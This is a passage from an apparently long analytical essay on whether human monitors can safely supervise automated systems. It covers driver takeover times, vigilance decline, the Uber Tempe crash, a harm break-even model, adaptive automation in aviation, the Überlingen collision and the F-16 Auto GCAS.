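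A few people may also not fit the curve. Suppose that 1 driver in 100 has fallen asleep and needs 90 seconds, while the rest follow the first column. The average rises only from 3 to 3.9 seconds, but the share of people who take more than 10 seconds rises from 0.3 to 1.3 percent. Extending the warning from 10 to 20 seconds would give nearly all of the slow but awake drivers enough time, but it would not help the ones who are asleep. The car needs a way to wake them or to reach a safe state on its own.

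Zhang and colleagues found that intervention times tend to vary more in conditions where the average is longer, so the average gives some information about slow drivers. But they warn that accidents may come from extremes beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, so they decline to say how much warning is safe.

### What the experiments leave out

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in the large analysis used a real car. People may react more slowly in a simulator because a crash there hurts nobody. Eriksson repeated the unhurried experiment with 12 drivers in a Tesla on English motorways, and the median takeover time fell from 4.6 to 3.1 seconds, though one takeover took 15.4 seconds. The Tesla drivers also had extra training and used a stalk by the steering wheel instead of the simulator's touchscreen, so being on a real road may not explain the whole drop. Liang and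 colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with each manufacturer's average between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Google's drivers averaged 0.84 seconds, but they were professionals testing prototypes, and ordinary owners are unlikely to match them.

Volunteers also expect something to happen, which *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) lists among the weaknesses of the evidence. Eriksson's drivers received a request to hand over or take back control every 30 to 45 seconds, while an owner might go weeks without one. Most experiments also tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers are about a second faster the second time. The experiments don't capture the loss of attention that builds up over hours and months of use. Researchers also left participants who did not react at all out of the average, which removed the cases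 that matter most for safety.

Researchers have measured how quickly drivers take over far more often than how well they do it. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies. All of them reported takeover times, but only eight reported how many drivers crashed and nine how close they came to a collision. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes. Urgency probably explains much of this, since people act faster in an emergency and are also more likely to crash. Either way, a short average takeover time is poor evidence that a system is safe.

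For anyone deciding whether to rely on a monitor, the largest gap in the evidence concerns silent failures. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request, and in those, timing usually began when a hazard became visible. In an older experiment cited in Eriksson's thesis, more than a third of the drivers did not regain control of the car after adaptive cruise control failed.

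Even a quick response to an alert may come too late if the failure began earlier. Comair Flight 3272, an airliner approaching Detroit in January 1997, had ice on its wings when it began a left turn on autopilot. The aircraft rolled further than the autopilot's target, and the autopilot turned the pilots' control wheels to the right to correct it. No alarm sounded until the roll passed 45 degrees, when the autopilot disconnected. The pilots steered against the roll within one second of the alarm, faster than nearly all the reactions in the driving experiments, but in less than two seconds the aircraft had rolled to 140 degrees, almost upside down, and it crashed.

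Cars can also alert the driver too late to be of much use. In tests of two real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the alerts came on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the vehicle left its lane. The driver has to act as a monitor for such failures rather than rely on the alert.

### Testing a new system

These gaps suggest how to test a new system, such as a motorway feature meant to let drivers read. The test team should start from the failure list and test announced and silent failures separately. In both cases, the team should measure the time from the start of the failure, rather than from any alert, until the car is out of danger.

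The participants should resemble the future owners, including older and tired people, and should do whatever the maker plans to let owners do. The failure should come after a long, uneventful drive. Germany's Insurers Accident Research ran a similar study with long automated drives and some participants who were slightly short of sleep, and followed the takeover request with another critical event. A second event shows whether the driver has understood the surroundings or is only holding the wheel.

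The main result should be how long each person's first takeover takes, because practice makes people faster. The team can warn participants beforehand that the car may behave unexpectedly, but not tell them when or how. Dangerous failures should be tested in a simulator, but repeating a milder takeover on a test track would show whether the simulator times are realistic.

Testing systems in a standard scene makes them easier to compare. *PADA-AD Test* presents one such procedure and describes an earlier one, in which the simulator screen goes black during automated driving at 100 km/h. When the request to take over sounds, the picture returns and the driver sees a moving construction site in the middle lane. Traffic in the other lanes determines which way is safe. The blank screen gives every driver the same lack of information, but it may make the task harder than it would be on the road,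 where a driver can glance up from a book.

The team should record glances, mirror checks, the first use of the controls, steering and near misses. It should keep recording for at least a minute after the takeover, because steering was slow to settle in Merat's simulator. It should count people who never respond as too slow.

Many published experiments have about 20 participants, which is too few to learn much about slow drivers. Even if all 20 take over in time, the true share of people who are too slow could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If everyone takes over in time, an experiment needs 59 participants to show that at least 95 percent of people are fast enough, 299 to show it for 99 percent, and nearly 3,000 for 99.9 percent.

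The right percentile of driver response time to design for depends on what happens when a driver responds too late. Eriksson argues for covering drivers up to the 95th percentile, as designers of seats and controls often do. If 100,000 cars each requested a takeover once a month, there would be 1.2 million requests a year. Drivers would respond too late 60,000 times a year under a 95th-percentile design and 1,200 times under a 99.9th-percentile design. Even 60,000 late responses may be tolerable if the car then stops safely off the road, but 1,200 is too many if it crashes.

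The margin in the time condition is added to the chosen percentile. Liang and colleagues calculated from the experiments they compared that the recommended warning time exceeded the average takeover time by 6 seconds. A longer warning time is not always better, because a driver may think a very early request is a false alarm and ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues think accidents may come from driver response times at the 99.999th percentile, and testing at that level would take nearly 300,000 people, each surprised once. No carmaker will run that test, so a car needs another safeguard if its failures would kill someone whenever the driver responds late.

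## Whether the monitor will still be paying attention

A monitor with enough time to intervene can still miss a failure because their attention has drifted. The takeover experiments provide little evidence about this, because most of the volunteers expected something to happen.

### What a monitor has to know

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. For example, a ball might roll into the road as a car steers itself past a row of parked vehicles. At the first level, the person in the driving seat sees the ball and notices that the car has not slowed. At the second, they realise that a child may be chasing the ball. At the third, they expect the child to run out within a second or two, and they brake.

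All three levels can fail in someone who only watches. Slides from the US National Academies describe the first two failures. As automation takes over more of a task, people look less at what it is doing and stop noticing when it goes wrong. Other people notice the problem but do not understand what the automation is doing, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a study of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation. Prediction is also hard because a monitor has to guess what the software will do, whereas a driver who is steering knows whether they are about to overtake the cyclist ahead.

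People seem to understand a task less well when they watch it than when they do it, even if they have the same information. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people worked on a navigation task with a computer adviser, which then failed. Those with poor situational awareness took longer to make decisions on their own afterwards. The amount of awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept during the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

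People are also poor judges of their own awareness, so an employer can't find out whether monitors are paying attention by asking them. Endsley's analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were when tested. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their situational awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. Both may be true, since a driver who isn't steering has more time to look around but can also more easily stop paying attention.

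### Why better automation makes the monitor's job harder

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), sets out the classic argument against relying on a person to watch an automated system. It is mainly about process plants, where engineers had automated normal operation and left operators to deal with whatever went wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can, then leave those same people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate.

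The first difficulty is that skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of monitoring, an expert may perform like a beginner. If the process swings about after such an operator takes over, they cannot easily tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy correction is the cause. And because people usually take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than normal operation requires.

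Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system must act before building up that knowledge.

Her third point is that monitoring may be impossible in principle. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Even that judgment may come too late, because an automatic system can mask a fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. The autopilot on Comair Flight 3272 similarly steered against the icy aircraft's roll before disconnecting.

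Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice on the job. She also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Endsley restates the argument as an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation and the more it does, the less likely its overseers are to be able to take over. Better automation can still reduce harm overall. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its monitor catches 90 of the failures. Engineers then improve it until it fails only 10 times a year, and the monitor, who now has little to do, catches 5. Missed failures fall from 10 to 5 a year, even though the monitor's catch rate falls from 90 to 50 percent. Planners who assumed the monitor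 would still catch 90 percent would wrongly expect only one missed failure a year.

### How long people can keep watching

Bainbridge took her evidence that attention fades from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied the problem in the 1940s because wartime radar operators were missing signals. His participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small equal steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. In a two-hour session, they missed a larger share of the double jumps after the first half-hour than during it.

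Bainbridge concluded from this that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That overstates the results, since Mackworth's participants still caught roughly three-quarters of the double jumps at the end. That rate may be useful where other safeguards exist, but it is below the 90 percent that Britain's Health and Safety Executive ordinarily lets a plant owner claim for an alarm and the operator who responds to it.

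Later researchers have questioned how well such experiments represent real work, since a blank clock face is duller than a road and missing a jump has no serious consequences. They also disagree about why attention declines. Some blame boredom, while others argue that sustained watching is hard mental work that wears people out. But the laboratory task was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the double jumps came every few minutes. A good driver-assistance feature may go thousands of kilometres without a dangerous failure, and people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

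### What drivers do over weeks and months

Mackworth's participants kept trying to do the task. Drivers who get used to a feature that steers for them may start doing something else.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied drivers over a month of ordinary use of Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 feature. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance.

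IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then lent Volvos to 29 people for four weeks each. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compares the first two weeks with the last two. One group had the standard software, a second had improved lane centring, and a third had updated attention reminders. The first two groups became more distracted by phones, food and other things in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted more than 30 percent of the time with partial automation on throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

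Each group had only nine or ten people, so the researchers could not say whether the software caused the differences. Drivers may also switch the feature on when the road is quiet and looking away seems safer, which would explain part of the contrast with manual driving. Even so, the updated reminders did not keep the third group's attention on the road.

A parallel study suggests one reason. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. According to Fast Company Middle East, the car issued 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating. A nudge cleared the warning whether or not the driver had looked at the road. IIHS found that many of the drivers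 soon learned how long the car waited between reminders.

These were private drivers with nobody supervising them, but monitors employed to watch can also stop watching. Uber trained the monitors in its self-driving tests, paid them to watch and dismissed those who did not, yet in March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian while the monitor was looking away.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A test driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and she died at the scene.

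The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and camera footage. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did | What the test driver did |
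|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove in the right-hand lane | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
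| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay | Still looking down |
| 1 | Continued the delay | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the driver steered | Began steering left, at 39 mph |

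The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software could not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The failure was silent, since the system reported no fault during the trip and gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before the crash.

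#### Where the driver was looking

The driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and its records show that it was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came about 23 minutes before the crash on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data show that she had not touched it.

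About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She was therefore performing quite well as a receptive user, but Uber was relying on her as a monitor.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was in plain view under the streetlights. A driver who braked hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her. Drivers took longer than that to brake, 2.1 seconds on average, in the experiment described earlier in which adaptive cruise control failed, so a watchful driver might still have hit the pedestrian, but at a lower speed.

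#### The brakes that Uber had switched off or delayed

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and there was no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car's braking system would have avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

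Uber's own system could brake, but Uber restricted it to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. When the system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second to check the hazard and give the driver time to act, but it did not alert the driver. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

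These choices would have been easier to defend if the driver had been a dependable safeguard. Uber treated her as its main protection in an emergency, but had made her more likely to stop watching.

#### How Uber supervised its monitors

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. This let the company run more cars, but it left drivers alone and required them to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet.

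Uber banned phones and filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors probably missed others because they checked so rarely. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe driver before the crash. She had completed the test route 73 times, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award.

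The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. That description is lenient, since the driver was streaming a television programme, but negligence and complacency are compatible explanations, because few people would watch television while driving if they expected to have to brake.

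Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What can keep a monitor effective

Uber suspended its tests after the crash and restarted them nine months later with shorter shifts, two people in each car, more training and cameras that check where the driver is looking. It also let the Volvo's emergency braking work and stopped delaying emergency braking by its own system. The NTSB thought these changes began to deal with the problem, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes.

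Shorter shifts are the easiest change to justify from Mackworth's results. Uber had allowed up to 10 hours of driving a day, with a compulsory break after 4.5 hours, and cut this to 4 hours in the driver's seat, with a break after 2. Short shifts help people who are trying to watch, but neither limit would have mattered in Tempe, where the car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

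A second person can spot a hazard that the first has missed and discourage the first from picking up a phone. Two people who each miss 20 percent of failures would together miss only 4 percent if their misses were independent. They are not independent when both people have watched the same system work perfectly for weeks, because both may have come to trust it, or each may assume that the other is watching. The second person also needs to be looking at the road, whereas the main job of the second person in Uber's original arrangement was recording information on a laptop.

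Another approach is to give the monitor something to do. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, which would maintain both their skills and their attention. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores a more permanent version, in which a person and a computer share a control task to different degrees. The task has to require the information that the monitor needs. Bainbridge pointed out that operators can fill in a log without noticing what the numbers are, and Uber's tablet drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Extra work can also backfire. In one study Bainbridge cites, operators with a computer aid still made all the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their workload.

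Training improves what monitors do once they notice a problem, but it has less effect on whether they are looking. The Tempe driver had passed a three-week course that included a closed track with motorised dummies standing in for jaywalking pedestrians, the hazard she later missed. Training also can't cover every fault, because instructors can't simulate one that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a similar point about engineers who treat people's variability as a liability, even though procedures and automation would not work without it.

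Drills with planted faults test attention directly. Airport security software, for example, inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener catches them. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, since the operator would stop trusting it. The airport drills avoid this problem because a false weapon does not suggest that the X-ray machine is broken. Drills are harder to run in cars, because nobody should make a car swerve towards a barrier in traffic. Dangerous faults should be tested in a simulator or on a closed track, although drivers there know they are taking a test. On the road, a tester could ask the driver to report something harmless, such as a wrong speed limit on the display, but this would show only that the driver was reading the display.

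#### Cameras that follow the driver's gaze

An attention-monitoring camera faces the driver and usually uses infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the driver's head and eyes, estimates where the driver is looking, and starts a timer when the gaze leaves the road. The system that Uber installed after the crash sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor who reviews the video. A camera checks attention more directly than a steering-wheel sensor does, because a driver can keep one hand on the wheel while reading a message.

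The chime alone might not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe. The driver looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, so a chime set to sound after 3 seconds would have left her 3 seconds. She had to brake hard at least 2 seconds before the impact to stop in time, so she would have had 1 second to look up, recognise the danger and reach the pedal. Earlier in the trip, she had taken 3 seconds to respond to the alert. The report to a supervisor could have done more, because somebody who saw the 26.5-second glance when it happened would have had more than 20 minutes to call her and end the test.

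Many carmakers have been slow to build good versions of these safeguards. When IIHS rated driver monitoring in 14 partial automation systems, nearly all scored poorly, according to Motor1's *IIHS* report. Even an accurate camera measures only where the eyes point, and a driver can look straight at a pedestrian while thinking about something else. In the survey that Endsley cites, 15 percent of Tesla drivers reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. A gaze camera can therefore detect when a monitor isn't watching, but not whether they are taking in what they see, so at best it confirms the first part of Endsley's first level.

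### Signs that a monitoring role is failing

Long glances away from the road are the easiest warning sign to measure. Supervisors should look at the longest glances as well as the average, which can mislead just as average takeover times do. Half-second glances may be mirror checks, but a car at 45 mph travels more than 500 metres during a 26.5-second glance. Comparing each person's first week with later ones also helps, since two of the three Volvo groups became more distracted during the month.

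Late responses to planted faults are stronger evidence, because these faults test whether the monitor has noticed and understood a problem. Assessors should compare each response time with the time to harm for that kind of failure, and count unreported faults as misses. If monitors regularly respond too late even when they expect a test, they will probably do worse when they don't, and the system needs another safeguard even if someone is formally assigned to monitor it.

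The third sign is that people dismiss alerts out of habit. A driver who does this nudges the wheel and carries on reading, whereas an attentive driver looks up. Both look the same in a log that records only how quickly the alert stopped, so the log should also record where the driver looked next. Fewer alerts don't necessarily mean the driver is paying more attention, because a driver who has learned the interval can nudge the wheel just before each alert is due.

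## Whether a monitor would reduce the harm

A monitor who is watching and has enough time to intervene will prevent some accidents. They may also cause others by braking hard when nothing is wrong or switching off a safety system that is working properly. A monitor makes a system safer only if they prevent more harm than they cause.

### Harm with and without a monitor

Without a monitor, the harm is the rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that lead to an accident unless a person steps in. With a monitor, it is the failures that the monitor does not catch, plus the accidents that come from mistaken interventions:

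harm without a monitor = F

harm with a monitor = F × (1 − w × a) + m

*F* is the number of dangerous failures in a given number of hours, and *m* is the number of harmful interventions in the same hours. The chance that the monitor is watching when a failure begins is *w*, and the chance that a watching monitor acts in time is *a*.

Suppose an early version of a self-driving car has 10 dangerous failures per 100,000 hours, each of which causes an accident unless its human monitor acts in time. The monitor is watching 70 percent of the time and, when watching, acts in time in 60 percent of cases. This prevents 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, of the accidents and leaves 5.8. Harmful interventions by the monitor cause another 0.5, for a total of 6.3 accidents instead of 10, so the monitor reduces the harm.

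Engineers then improve the software until it fails dangerously only 0.1 times per 100,000 hours. The monitor gets bored and watches 30 percent of the time, but grabs the wheel by mistake less often.

| Per 100,000 hours | Early version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures (F) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance of watching (w) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of acting in time if watching (a) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
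| Failures caught | 4.2 | 0.018 |
| Failures not caught | 5.8 | 0.082 |
| Harmful interventions (m) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total with a monitor | 6.3 | 0.132 |

The improved car has about a third more accidents with a monitor than without one. The figures are only illustrative, but there is a general reason to expect this pattern. Better software makes failures rarer, but many mistaken interventions happen while the system is working correctly, and the monitor still has just as many hours in which to make them.

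*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a harmful intervention at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A blockage stopped the flow of cooling water, the reactor shut down, and backup pumps started automatically. But water was draining out through a relief valve that had stuck open. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

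The calculation should use the chance that the person is watching when a failure begins. This may be higher than the average over a whole shift if drivers mostly look away on quiet roads. The chance that a watching person acts in time may also differ between failures. An average of 0.6 might mean that the person always catches six failures in ten and can never catch the other four. Those four need automatic protection, because greater attention would not help.

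Harmful interventions are the hardest to count, because a monitor who causes a crash may believe the system was about to cause a worse one. Assessors could replay each intervention in a simulator to see what the system would have done if left alone.

### Where the break-even point lies

A monitor reduces the number of accidents only if the failures caught outnumber the harmful interventions:

F × w × a > m

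The break-even failure rate is therefore m ÷ (w × a). For the early car, it is 0.5 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.2 failures per 100,000 hours, far below the actual rate of 10. For the improved car, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.28, which is above the actual rate of 0.1. The next table shows the value of each estimate at which the monitor would make no difference, with the other estimates unchanged.

| Estimate changed | Early version | Improved version |
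|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | From 10 to 1.2 | From 0.1 to 0.28 |
| Chance of watching | From 0.7 to 0.08 | From 0.3 to 0.83 |
| Chance of acting in time | From 0.6 to 0.07 | No value is high enough |
| Harmful interventions | From 0.5 to 4.2 | From 0.05 to 0.018 |

A monitor in the early car would still be justified even if any of the estimates were far off. In the improved car, training the monitor to react faster would not be enough on its own, because even a monitor who always acted in time when watching would catch only 0.03 failures while causing 0.05 accidents. Better attention could be enough, but the monitor would have to watch 83 percent of the time while almost nothing happened.

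The estimate that most affects the result differs between the two cars. For the early car, a 10 percent change in the failure rate, the chance of watching or the chance of acting in time changes the result by 0.42 accidents, while a 10 percent change in harmful interventions changes it by only 0.05. For the improved car, harmful interventions affect the result almost three times as much as any of the other estimates. The break-even rate of 0.018 is one harmful intervention in about 5.6 million hours. Rates this low are very hard to measure, and few operators have enough driving records to distinguish that rate from the one in 2 million assumed in the example.

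### Severity and cost

Counting accidents gives a fatal crash and a dented bumper the same weight. Suppose an uncaught failure of the improved car usually causes a high-speed crash and kills 0.1 people on average, while a harmful intervention usually causes another car to bump it from behind and kills 0.01. Per 100,000 hours, the monitor then prevents 0.0018 deaths and causes 0.0005, so it reduces deaths even though it increases accidents.

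Assessors should estimate deaths, serious injuries and damage separately before weighing them against one another. This lets them credit a monitor who brakes too late to avoid a crash but early enough to make it less severe, a benefit that a count of accidents would not show.

A monitor's cost is a separate question from whether it reduces harm. At $40 an hour, a monitor costs $4 million per 100,000 hours. In the early car, that money prevents 3.7 accidents, at about $1.1 million each. In the improved car, it prevents 0.0013 deaths, or one for every $3 billion, and almost any other safety measure would save more lives for the money. An expensive monitor may reduce harm, and an unpaid one, such as the car's owner, may increase it, so assessors who combine cost and harm into a single score could choose a monitor because it is cheap.

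### When the better decision-maker changes with the time left

The calculation above uses a single figure for the chance of acting in time, but that chance falls as the time available shrinks. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe Sheridan and Parasuraman's earlier comparison of people and automation, which considered only how accurately each decided. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki added time to the comparison, using the example of an engine failing as an airliner speeds down the runway.

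The pilot has to choose between stopping and taking off. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the weather and the runway. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, points out that pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and start slowing down.

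Inagaki's model compares the expected loss after an engine alert sounds, which is the average loss across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It allows for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. It also allows for pilots who hesitate because they cannot tell whether the alert is true. The loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances.

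Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the situation.

To see why, suppose that a pilot with several seconds to think judges 95 percent of alerts correctly, while a computer judges 90 percent correctly. The pilot should decide. With one second left, the pilot may reach the right decision in time only 60 percent of the time, while the computer still manages 90 percent. (These percentages are illustrative and do not come from Inagaki's model.)

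The message "Engine failure" means stop the takeoff before V1 but continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead, which would still leave the decision with the pilot. But in experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority shifted between person and computer.

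Many designers object on principle to giving a computer the final say. Computers fail too, and if one can overrule its operators, they may have to watch it closely on top of their other work. Inagaki finds this principle reasonable but doubts that it always holds, because people who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. The laboratory evidence he reviews is mixed. In one experiment, people managed a set of tasks more efficiently if they chose when to switch on the automation. Other experiments suggested that the computer should make that choice if the workload rises suddenly, and that tired people are less likely to switch on automation that would help them.

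### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. When both aircraft have it, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

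The times below come from FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
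| 19 | The controller gave the Boeing's position as ahead to the right, although it was coming from the left |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reported their descent by radio while the controller was busy with another flight |
| 8 | TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided, both having descended |

The Russian co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Their flight manual gave the controller's instructions priority over TCAS, while the Boeing's operator had taught its crews to put TCAS first. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would not have collided.

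The controller was working alone and moving between two workstations about three metres apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone line. A German controller who saw the danger called three times but could not get through.

Germany's accident investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed contradictory international rules and the Swiss air traffic company, which let one controller work alone at night. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, changed its procedures from November 2003 to stress that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction and never manoeuvre against it.

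A similar conflict had already occurred in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then instructed the 747's crew to climb, but they followed the controller. The other aircraft was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. The crews could see each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people.

In the terms of the harm calculation, the Überlingen controller's instruction was a harmful intervention. Removing controllers would not necessarily make flying safer, though, because they keep aircraft apart long before TCAS acts. As in Inagaki's take-off, the better decision-maker depended on the time left. A controller with several minutes can see the wider traffic and choose a sensible route. At Überlingen, the two TCAS computers had already coordinated a solution with 36 seconds left, so an instruction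 from someone who did not know about it could only interfere.

TCAS still relies on the pilots to start climbing or descending within five seconds, which a fighter pilot who has passed out cannot do.

### Fighter jets that take over from the pilot

In 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, the pilot flew a working aircraft into the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Sometimes the pilot was disoriented or distracted, or had passed out because a tight turn drained blood from the brain.

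The US Air Force first tried to prevent collisions by warning pilots. This was not enough, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), because false alarms made pilots trust the warnings less, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and a conscious one might not recognise the warning or might make the wrong manoeuvre.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control instead. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid the collision. They therefore considered it more important to avoid unnecessary interventions than to prevent every crash.

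To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The "nuisance budget" is the designers' term for the time between that point and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. The system acts within this time, late enough that a pilot who was going to pull up would already have done so.

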